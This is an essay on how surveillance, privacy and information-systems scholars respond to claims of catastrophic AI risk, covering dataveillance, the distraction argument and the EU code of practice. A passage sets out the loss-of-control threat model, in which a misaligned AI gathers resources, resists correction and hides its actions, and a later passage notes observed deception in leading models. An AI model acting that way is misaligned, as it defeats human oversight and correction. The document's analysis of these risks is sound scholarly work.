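# Surveillance and Privacy Scholarship in the Debate over Catastrophic AI Risk

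## The scholars and the risk claims they answer

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or suffers permanent ruin. Computer scientists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies have led the public argument about these risks. Researchers in information systems, privacy law and surveillance studies come to it from a related subject, having studied for decades what happens when powerful institutions collect data about people, automate decisions about them and promise safety in return.

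Some of these scholars think talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way. Others doubt the forecasts or describe different routes to disaster. They also know a good deal about how oversight works and fails, which is relevant because most proposals for making AI safe depend on some form of oversight.

### Three overlapping fields

Information systems is the study of how organisations build and use computing. Its researchers ask why a software project fails, or what changes in an office once a computer records the work. Shoshana Zuboff's *Big other* (2015) looks back on some twenty years of workplace fieldwork and her early observation that automating a job with a machine also produces a record of it. By the 1980s those records already covered phone calls, keystrokes and bathroom breaks, and they led to contests over who would get to learn from them. The Australian consultant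 and researcher Roger Clarke complained in *Data Surveillance* (1997) that the discipline paid very little attention to values or public policy.

Privacy law and theory concern what claims people have over information about themselves, and when the law should enforce those claims. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described a right to decide how far to share one's thoughts and feelings with others. Vitaly Shmatikov's university lectures, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, add two later definitions. Charles Fried defines privacy as control over information about oneself, and Ruth Gavison defines it as a limit on other people's access to a person. Legislatures acted later than the theorists. According to Clarke, most advanced western countries passed privacy statutes in the 1970s. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, codified the common rules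 in 1980, and Australia did not legislate until 1988.

Surveillance studies is younger and draws on sociology, criminology and geography. Surveillance here means the systematic monitoring of people to influence, manage, protect or control them. Pete Fussey (2022), in *Seeing Surveillance*, remembers how little there was to read on it in the late 1990s. A workshop at the University of Hull in 2000 led to the journal *Surveillance & Society*, which first appeared in 2002 and has always been free to read. The Surveillance Studies Network, a charity dating from 2006, owns the journal and runs a conference every two years. The field developed during the "war on terror", and security has been one of its main subjects ever since, together with the body, labour, commerce and the spread of digital data.

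Clarke works in all three fields. According to *Roger Clarke's 'AI Contributions'* (Clarke, 2025), he holds visiting posts in law at one Australian university and in computing at another. He publishes in journals of information systems, computer law and information policy, and was lead author of the UK data protection regulator's 2007 handbook for organisations on assessing a project's effects on privacy. He is an outsider to AI who says he has never been a practitioner and thinks the field was misconceived from the beginning. Zuboff's work also crosses these fields. *Big other* appeared in an information systems journal, and surveillance scholars now cite it frequently.

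### The ideas they work with

The panopticon is a prison design that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham promoted in the late eighteenth century. He credited the idea to his younger brother Samuel, who built a school on the same principle in Russia in 1807, as Philip Steadman describes in *Samuel Bentham's Panopticon*. Jeremy lobbied for twenty years but never got his prison built in England. In the design, a ring of cells surrounds a tower. Each cell has a window on either side, so that light from behind makes the inmate visible from the tower, while blinds hide whether anyone is there. Michel Foucault (1995), in *Discipline & Punish*, first published in French in 1975, took this as a model of how modern institutions exercise power. Bentham's rule was that power should be "visible and unverifiable". The inmate always sees the tower but never knows whether a guard is looking, so he polices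 himself even when no guard is there. An employee who knows that her employer's software might be recording her screen at any moment is in much the same position.

Surveillance scholars have grown tired of the panopticon metaphor. Fussey calls the habit of coining new words in "-opticon" tedious, but it continues. *Rise of the algopticon* (2026) adds a word for prediction by algorithm. A more serious problem is that the panopticon works only on people who know about the tower, while much modern data collection works better when people don't know it exists.

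Clarke coined the word "dataveillance" for that kind of monitoring in 1986 and analysed it in a 1988 paper. *Roger Clarke's Dataveillance and Information Privacy Home-Page* defines it as the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor what people do or say. Clarke argued that following a person takes staff and time, which limits how many people anyone can follow. Once ordinary life leaves a trail of records, a computer can search everyone's trail with little effort, and the limit disappears. For example, Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that Clarke has studied in detail, compared benefit payments with tax records and automatically sent people demands for money, many of them mistaken, without any official needing to watch them.

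Kevin Haggerty and Ericson (2000), in *The surveillant assemblage*, asked what happens when separate systems of this sort join up. They borrowed "assemblage" from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who used it to mean a working arrangement of unlike parts that nobody designed as a whole. Each system takes a fragment of a person (a purchase, a journey, a face), and the fragments come together elsewhere as a "data double", a profile that institutions act on. In an early case, Toronto's police gave officers laptops in their patrol cars in 2001 that connected to the force's own files, the province's driving licence records, a national list of suspects and a commercial database. The sources already existed, but one officer could now search them all from the car.

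In 2025 *Surveillance & Society* marked the idea's twenty-fifth anniversary with a set of critical essays, two of which bear directly on AI. Eneman, Ljungberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Ontological Shift in Surveillance*, point out that older databases looked up a person's record, while live facial recognition estimates the probability that a face in the street resembles one on a list. Police may then act on the resemblance. Sarah Lageson (2025), in *The artificially unintelligent data double*, argues that data doubles have become more powerful while remaining badly flawed. Abbey and Akbari (2025), in *A Critique of Surveillant Assemblage*, criticize the theory itself, arguing that the original article treated surveillance as if it fell on everyone alike and people never pushed back. They mention refugees who must submit to iris scans to receive aid, and migrants who choose an accent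 for an asylum interview because they know what the interviewer is listening for. The essays establish that the 2000 model describes the joining of databases better than it describes prediction, but they are conceptual, and none measures how often a data double leads an institution into error.

Social sorting is the use of surveillance to put people into categories and then treat those categories differently. The term comes from the sociologist David Lyon (2005), whose collection *Surveillance as Social Sorting* first came out in 2003. One of his examples is a marketing firm that divided Canada into clusters by postcode, from "Urban Elite" down to "Big City Stress". Companies gave the valuable clusters special offers and prompt service, and gave the rest less. People rarely learn the criteria used to sort them, and Lyon (2007) asks who can know what standard a lender used to turn down a loan.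 Lyon says that he is not describing a conspiracy, and that surveillance is always ambiguous, since the phone tracking that lets an employer locate someone also lets an ambulance find them. He objects that the language of privacy treats the harm as an individual matter, when sorting acts on whole groups.

Surveillance capitalism is Zuboff's name for an economy that profits from predicting and shaping behaviour with personal data. In her account of Google, the company analyses the data people leave when they search to predict which advertisements they will click, and advertisers bid for the space in an auction. Better predictions fetch more money, so the company has a reason to collect more data, including data nobody has offered it. Prediction then becomes a means of control. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, suggested that a lender could prevent a car from starting once the borrower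 missed payments. Varian saw a benefit in this, because monitoring makes possible some deals that would otherwise be too risky, and a borrower with poor credit might agree with him. Zuboff thought it meant that a contract would no longer be a relation of trust between two parties. *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Zuboff, 2020) goes further and treats surveillance capitalism's threat to human nature as being as serious as the threat industrial capitalism posed to the natural world. Clarke, who has described the same business model under the name "digital surveillance economy", calls his own version "more grounded".

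Contextual integrity is a test for when a flow of information violates privacy. Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed it because older theories gave poor answers about surveillance in public places, where people are in plain view anyway. Every social setting, she argues, has norms about information, and Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, breaks those norms into parts:

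- the type of information;
- the people involved, meaning whoever sends it, whoever receives it and whomever it concerns;
- the terms on which it moves, such as confidentiality, consent or legal compulsion.

For example, a toll collector who accepts cash sees a car briefly and forgets it. An electronic tag sends the car's identity to a central database, which stores it with past trips and credit card details. The driver is in public in both cases, but the tag changes the recipient, the information and the terms, so the switch calls for scrutiny under the test.

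Nissenbaum partly accepts the objection that her test favours whatever people are used to. She treats a breach of existing norms as only a warning, and then asks whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting. For example, secret ballots for voters and open votes for members of parliament both serve democracy. The test is weakest where a setting is too new to have settled norms. Her example was web search, and conversation with a chatbot raises the same difficulty.

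### The claims about catastrophe

The best-known warning about catastrophic AI risk is a single sentence, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced it on 30 May. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' post, notes Meta's absence. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement could attract so many signatories partly because it didn't specify how extinction would come about.

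AI has advanced a long way since then. As of late 2026, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They often complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they write most of the code at the companies that develop them. They have also settled famous open problems in mathematics.

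People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe expect different kinds, and many fear a loss of control. Their argument starts with how developers make AI systems. Developers train them and never write down the systems' aims. Training favours behaviour that scores well, but different aims can produce the same good scores. A system may therefore pass its tests and still be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a capable misaligned system would have grounds to gather resources, resist correction and hide what it was doing, even if it did not hate people. If it succeeded, nobody would get a second try. The argument depends on two assumptions that critics contest: that training produces stable aims which reach beyond the task at hand, and that people would fail to notice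 in time.

Misuse is a risk even without a misaligned system, because a small group or one person could get an AI's help with an atrocity. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, included bioweapons in his list of dangers when the statement came out. The reasoning is that few people have ever wanted to cause mass death and most of them lacked the skill, so an AI that supplies the skill removes an unplanned protection. How much protection the lack of skill provided is open to dispute, since making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory practice.

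The remaining claim concerns concentration of power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can refuse. If AI does their work, a government or a company could hold power without anyone's cooperation, perhaps permanently. Zuboff made a similar argument in 2015, when she wrote that large technology firms had already stopped depending on the public in the way that industrial firms once did. Detroit's three biggest carmakers took in $250 billion in 1990 with 1.2 million employees, while Silicon Valley's three biggest companies took in $247 billion in 2014 with 137,000. She reasoned that early industrialists risked ruining themselves if they crushed popular demands, and that Google runs no such risk. The figures support her point about labour but give less support to her wider claim about dependence on the public, because a company that sells advertising still needs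 people to visit and see the ads.

### What oversight can mean

Each of these fears leads to a call for oversight, but "oversight" can mean three different activities, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

Oversight can mean watching people, as when a welfare agency matches records or a police force uses facial recognition. Someone worried about misuse may want AI companies to screen users' requests. The watcher usually has more power than the people being watched, and most of the concepts above, from the panopticon to social sorting, came from cases like these. Scholars use them to warn about error, unequal treatment and function creep, in which a system gradually takes on uses beyond the one people accepted.

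Watching companies reverses the balance of power, because a company may have more money and expertise than the regulator, court or outside auditor examining it. German authorities discovered that Google's Street View cars, which photographed roads for its maps, had also collected data from private Wi-Fi networks. In the United States, 38 states sued the company and settled for $7 million. Zuboff regards such penalties as a negligible cost of doing business and concludes that Google has faced no meaningful public oversight. The difficulty in such cases is accountability, which requires someone who can demand an explanation and impose consequences.

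AI researchers often use "oversight" to mean watching AI systems. Engineers test a model before release, record what it does afterwards and keep a way to stop it. Their main worry is whether a person can judge work that is too fast, long or difficult to check.

In practice the three get mixed up, because a record of what a chatbot did is also a record of what somebody typed. Storing every conversation to catch a misbehaving model gives a company a great deal of information about its users but doesn't tell the public anything more about the company.

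## The argument that extinction talk distracts from data power

Many scholars of privacy and surveillance respond to the extinction warnings by asking who gains from them. They suspect that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from data power, the hold that a company or government gets over people by knowing a great deal about them. Critics often put the argument in a sentence or two, but it has four steps:

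1. Legislators, regulators and journalists have limited time and money to spend on AI.
2. Warnings of extinction take up a large share of both.
3. Present harms such as surveillance therefore go unregulated, and the companies responsible profit.
4. So the warnings serve the companies whose executives issue them.

### Who defends which step

The American law professor Ryan Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, gave an early version of the first half of this argument. His article lists questions AI raised for lawmakers, including several about data. Facial recognition could end anonymity in public places, and software could work out private facts from public habits. A handful of companies held far more data than anyone else, and they cited their customers' privacy as a reason not to share it.

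Calo discussed extinction last and judged that AI posed no such threat in the foreseeable future. His main objection to dwelling on it was that policymakers who spent their time on a remote danger would have less for these other questions, and funders might lose interest in research on AI's present effects. He called this outcome an "AI Policy Winter", a term he took from the information scientist Solon Barocas. Calo accused nobody of bad faith, and he allowed that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserved some thought. He presented the distraction as a possibility and gave no example of a law that had failed because of it.

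By 2023 the heads of AI companies were themselves warning of extinction, and critics began attributing a motive to them. In a one-page magazine article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2024) begin with wrongful arrests and "an expanding surveillance dragnet". They then turn to the executives who met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call toothless. They argue that the companies use research reports to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and that the public should not be fooled.

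Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism explains why a company might want such a distraction. If its profits depend on predicting people's behaviour from their data, a strict privacy law directly threatens its revenue. But Zuboff developed the theory years before any executive signed a statement about extinction. It supports the claim that companies gain from weak regulation, but does not show whether they issue warnings to get that regulation.

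Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and later became president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, regards AI as a product of the surveillance business. The companies best placed to build it had already spent years gathering data and computing capacity to sell advertising. She argues that warnings about runaway machines draw attention away from the power of those companies. *The AGI Mythology* (AI Now Institute, 2025) describes another commercial motive. Companies centre their pitch to investors on the transformative effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what AI will do. An executive could easily have both this motive and the separate one of deflecting privacy law.

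Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). If AGI is an illusion, people who fear it are mistaken, but the further claim that they do harm by distracting digital governance needs its own evidence.

### Three claims that do not imply one another

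Critics often treat three claims as one: that the risk of extinction isn't real, that discussing it draws attention away from other concerns, and that people discuss it for commercial reasons. Any of these could be true without the others.

A real danger can crowd out other concerns. A hospital that spends its whole budget preparing for a pandemic will neglect its diabetic patients even if the pandemic comes. A false alarm may crowd out nothing if most people hear it and carry on with their work. The motives behind a warning don't show whether the danger is real. A locksmith who warns of burglars makes money from the warning, but there may still be burglars. Motives also don't show whether a warning distracts people, since sincere campaigners can take up all of a minister's time and a company that tries to distract the minister can fail.

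The critics don't all make the same claims. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, published a position paper by Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp called *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. It accepts that long-term risks from AI are serious but objects to how much attention and money AGI receives. Hanna and Bender deny that language models can reason at all. That denial has become hard to defend now that AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics. Their complaint about regulators doesn't depend on it, though, because a facial recognition system can send the police to the wrong person's door whether or not some other system could threaten humanity.

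The fullest recent case for a commercial motive also comes from AlgorithmWatch, in Nicolas Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). It starts with a meeting of American cigarette executives in New York in December 1953. They decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by shifting attention from documented harms to potential ones. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. The EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time, with discrimination and deepfakes among the main concerns. In September 2023 the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and moments later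 praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

This sequence shows that companies had an opportunity, but not what they intended. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan is unlikely and supposes that executives noticed how well the story worked. The comparison with tobacco can also support the opposite conclusion. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that tobacco and energy companies normally play down the dangers of their products, and that a company that emphasized them would invite regulation. An industry that does so anyway may have found a cleverer strategy, or its leaders may believe what they are saying. The motive is also harder to attribute to people who gave up a position to speak. Hinton said he left Google in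 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

### Whether the warnings crowd out other concerns

Crowding out matters most for policy because, if it happens, it does harm regardless of motive. Besides limited time, Müller and Spielkamp point to how some people compare risks. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. Someone who multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by all the people who might otherwise live gets a number that no present harm can match. A violation of someone's rights then counts for almost nothing, even though the point of a right is that benefits elsewhere should not simply outweigh it. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that near-term and long-term work could in theory inform each other, but that this calculation prevents it.

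The mechanism is real for people who count future generations in their reasoning, but someone can also fear catastrophe because they think AI might kill people now alive.

Müller and Spielkamp also examine funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had put $336 million into AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. These facts are good evidence of influence but weaker evidence that the money displaced privacy research, which the same donors might never have funded.

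Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about existential risk makes the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also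 rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms didn't fall, and in the first experiment people's estimates of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

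In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). No such drop appeared in the third experiment, which was larger.

So a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people stop caring about bias or misinformation, although critics had often assumed they did. But a survey can't reproduce the scarcity that the argument depends on. A respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee that holds six hearings on extinction has six fewer to hold on data brokers. The experiments also measured reactions to a single reading rather than to years of coverage, and they grouped immediate harms together, so they can't show whether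 concern about surveillance in particular fell. They did not examine legislators or research budgets. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

Other evidence suggests that talk of extinction has less hold on the public than critics fear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, such warnings are a poor way to monopolise the public's attention, but they could still occupy ministers and donors, who are fewer and easier to reach.

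The evidence that extinction talk distracts politicians consists mostly of examples. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, break the distraction argument into four alleged effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy discussion, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. They ask whether each effect occurs, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think it more likely that the release of ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm than that the alarm caused the investment. They add that executives had influence over policy long before they mentioned extinction.

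Their best evidence on legislation comes from California. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI likewise dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In Britain, some legislators had evidently accepted the distraction argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe.

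Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they concede that some distraction may occur. They are not all neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a moratorium. A more serious limitation is that a few laws and vetoes can refute the claim that politicians ignore present harms altogether, but not the more modest claim that politicians would have done more without the talk of extinction. The four effects that Swoboda and colleagues consider also leave out the philanthropic money and staff placements that trouble Müller and Spielkamp.

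### What the EU's code of practice requires

Rule-making allows a closer test of the distraction argument, because a mandatory list of risks has to leave some out. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission describes as voluntary.

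A company that signs the safety chapter must always assess four risks, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University summarises them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- harmful manipulation.

The first three are familiar from arguments about catastrophe, and only manipulation comes close to what surveillance scholars study.

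The third draft of the code, in March 2025, put privacy and discrimination on a list of optional risks. Companies had to define levels of severity for each risk on the mandatory list and say which level was unacceptable, but they didn't have to do this for the optional ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). In a joint letter (2025), civil society groups complained that fundamental rights now appeared only "on an informational basis".

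The drafters wrote that other laws dealt with these harms better, including other parts of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. CDT found gaps in each of those laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished products, not to the underlying model. Lawyers were still working out how the GDPR applies to models. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

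The drafters also read the AI Act as covering only risks that arise from a model's most advanced capabilities, which excludes older problems such as bias. CDT responded by pointing to research on African American English. As models grew larger, they understood the dialect better but could become more prejudiced against its speakers, so this harm did increase with capability.

The final version, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), partly reversed that change. Companies must identify risks beyond the mandatory four, and the examples they must consider include privacy and the protection of personal data. A company may still leave a privacy risk off its list if it decides the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The code gives fundamental rights more force in its rules on reporting incidents. If a company learns that its model was involved in a breach of EU laws protecting those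 rights, it has 15 days to report the incident.

This is fairly good evidence for part of the crowding-out claim. When the drafters had to choose, they made the risks of weapons and loss of control compulsory and left privacy to each company's judgement. But they listed "concentration of power", one of the main fears about catastrophe, among the same examples as privacy, so they didn't simply favour catastrophic risks over everyday ones. The EU also already had a large body of privacy law and very little law on AI escaping control. It may be sensible for a new code to concentrate on what existing law omits, provided that existing law protects privacy well enough, but CDT's analysis gives reasons to doubt that it does.

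Belief in extinction risk doesn't explain the choice very well either. CDT notes that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts privacy among the systemic risks. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, chaired that report and was one of the chairs who led the drafting of the code.

### Security and privacy scholars who signed

Some specialists in security and privacy take catastrophic risk seriously, which counts against the view that the two concerns must compete. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on security and privacy, signed the 2023 statement.

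Bruce Schneier also signed the statement. He is a poor example of a convert, though people sometimes cite him as one because he has written about surveillance for many years. Days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) wrote that he does not think AI could drive humanity extinct. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, and thought that asking for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". The catastrophe he had in mind involved hacking and bad incentives in systems that act on the physical world, where a single flaw can expose every machine of the same type. He also agreed with three of the statement's critics that more urgent risks deserve more weight, including the loss of freedom to "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous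 corporations".

Schneier and Hinton both signed the one-sentence statement, but only Hinton fears extinction, so a count of signatures does not show how many signatories share that fear. Critics who attribute a commercial motive to the statement as a whole also overlook the signatories' different reasons for signing.

Funders concerned with extinction sometimes pay for critiques of surveillance as well. The Future of Life Institute helped to pay for *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, by the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian (2025). The article describes a ratchet in which AI needs personal data to make predictions, and the predictions create a market for more data. It lists the results, from police requests for doorbell video to a US government programme that used AI to search the social media accounts of student visa holders. This is a small example,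 and it shows little about where most of the institute's money goes.

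## Doubts about forecasts and about machine intelligence

Some critics set motives aside and dispute the reasoning behind the warnings, since a warning can serve somebody's interests and still be right. Roger Clarke thinks the people who build AI chose the wrong goal. The editors of an information systems journal want researchers to study predictions about AI, including frightening ones, as a subject in their own right. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly and that nobody can usefully quantify the risk of extinction. Most of these arguments predate the events of 2026, and some have held up better than others.

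### Clarke's objection to the goal

Clarke (2023) goes back to the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name, in which a group of researchers conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. By 1960 the conjecture had become a belief, and Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to replace people in any function of an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years". Clarke's main objection is that replicating human intelligence was never a worthwhile goal. In *How to Avoid a 'Robot Apocalypse'* (2026) he points out that the world had close to 3 billion human intelligences in 1955 and has more than 8 billion now, and asks what humankind gains from devices that replicate them. Humankind's interests may differ from those of an employer, who could gain a machine that works all night for no wages.

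Clarke argues that harm comes when an organisation delegates decisions to a machine that can't make them reliably or fairly. Letting a car's computer adjust the fuel mix is uncontroversial. He sets out six levels of autonomy. At the lowest three, a person decides and the machine advises, though its advice may sway the person too much. At the next two, the machine decides and a person has a limited opportunity to intervene. At the sixth, nobody can control what the machine does. A machine can do damage at the upper levels without being clever or having aims of its own; Robodebt, for example, did little more than compare two sets of records.

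Autonomy is one of five features that Clarke blames for AI's harms. The second and third are that developers too readily assume that their data mean what they appear to mean, and that their inference method suits the data. For example, they may treat answers on a scale from "least" to "most" as if the steps between them were equal. The fourth feature is opacity. A neural network judges a new case by its similarity to past ones and, in Clarke's view, contains no theory of the world from which anyone could derive a reason for the result. The fifth is irresponsibility. A long chain of researchers, manufacturers and users separates the laboratory from the harm, and in many countries few of them are legally liable.

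Clarke proposes building tools that do what people do badly and combining them with what people do well. He calls such tools "complementary artefact intelligence" and the combination "augmented intelligence". He still accepts autonomy in some cases, such as a rover on Mars, which has to steer itself because radio signals take about 20 minutes to make the trip and a driver on Earth would always react too late.

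Clarke was wrong about where the technology was going. In January 2023 he wrote that the euphoria over AI was fading and that another "hard AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, lay ahead. His warning about delegation doesn't depend on that forecast, and it matters more as machines improve, because people hand more over to them. His remedy of giving people complementary tools is harder to defend, because competition favours an agent if it can finish a job alone for less than it costs to employ a person with such a tool. Clarke also wants legal safeguards, but in 2026 he listed dropping the term "artificial intelligence" among the steps needed to stop the technology running out of control, which probably overstates what a change of vocabulary can do.

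### Hype as a subject of research

Clarke's own discipline has started to take an interest in predictions like Simon's. In *Prediction, hype, and fear* (2026), Willcocks, Currie and colleagues argue that information systems researchers are well placed to study claims about the future of AI but poorly equipped to do it. They want researchers to distinguish prediction, projection, possibility and hype. In *Digital futures* (2025), the same four editors had defined a field of "digital futures" as the study of diverse long-term scenarios that digital technology might shape.

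People often confuse possibilities, projections and predictions when they discuss catastrophe. "AI could kill everyone" states a possibility. "AI will do a month's work unaided by 2028 if the trend continues" is a projection, because it depends on the trend. A journalist who reports either as a prediction changes its meaning. Willcocks and colleagues recommend sorting such claims with established techniques from futures studies and with Bayesian methods, in which a researcher starts with a degree of belief and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. They doubt that the Gartner Hype Cycle, a consultancy's curve running from inflated expectations through disillusionment to productive use, does much to guide practice.

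They propose four lenses for studying AI: capability, adoption, value and consequence. For courtroom translation software, capability is whether it can translate testimony accurately, and adoption is whether courts use it. It has value if it saves money or shortens delays. The consequences include what happens to an asylum seeker whose answer it mistranslates. Good results through one lens don't guarantee good results through the next, and many forecasts of catastrophe go straight from capability to consequence. That is sometimes legitimate, because a terrorist who gets a system's help with a weapon can cause a disaster even if hardly anyone else has adopted the system.

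The editors don't dismiss the fears. They name two neglected problems that people who worry about catastrophe would recognise: bad actors who deploy AI at scale and a structural over-dependence on imperfect AI. But they offer a research programme that doesn't yet provide a way to judge which predictions to believe.

### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan, like Clarke, came to this debate from the study of personal data. In 2008 he and Vitaly Shmatikov showed they could identify individual Netflix customers from film ratings the company had released as anonymous. In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published his essay with Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies transformed society, but over decades and under human control.

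They distinguish four stages that people tend to lump together. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt the products, and use then spreads through society as organisations and laws adjust. Different limits apply to the speed of each stage, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce a sudden change in the world. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they rebuilt their factories around the production line. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

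AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The hospital software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis that somebody had already noticed.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control. They think the concern should be power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that a capable system doesn't get power unless people grant it. They would withhold it through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. They also expect bad systems to fail early, so a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them as fast as possible would never get to run a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until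 it had power, and they admit that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard deception as an engineering problem that AI itself will help to solve.

They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit damage from whatever happens. They favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattack, all of which would help even if they are wrong about AI. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. They concede that one of their alternatives, encouraging the release of open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared.

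This is a good argument against the idea that a clever enough machine would transform every hospital and factory overnight. It is less reassuring about dangers that require little adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and AI companies can use a new model themselves without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

### What a probability of extinction means

Governments want to know how likely a disaster is before deciding how much to spend on preventing it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could justify to a sceptic an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but AI has never caused an extinction, and the extinction of animal species is little help in predicting whether people would lose control of a machine.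 Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

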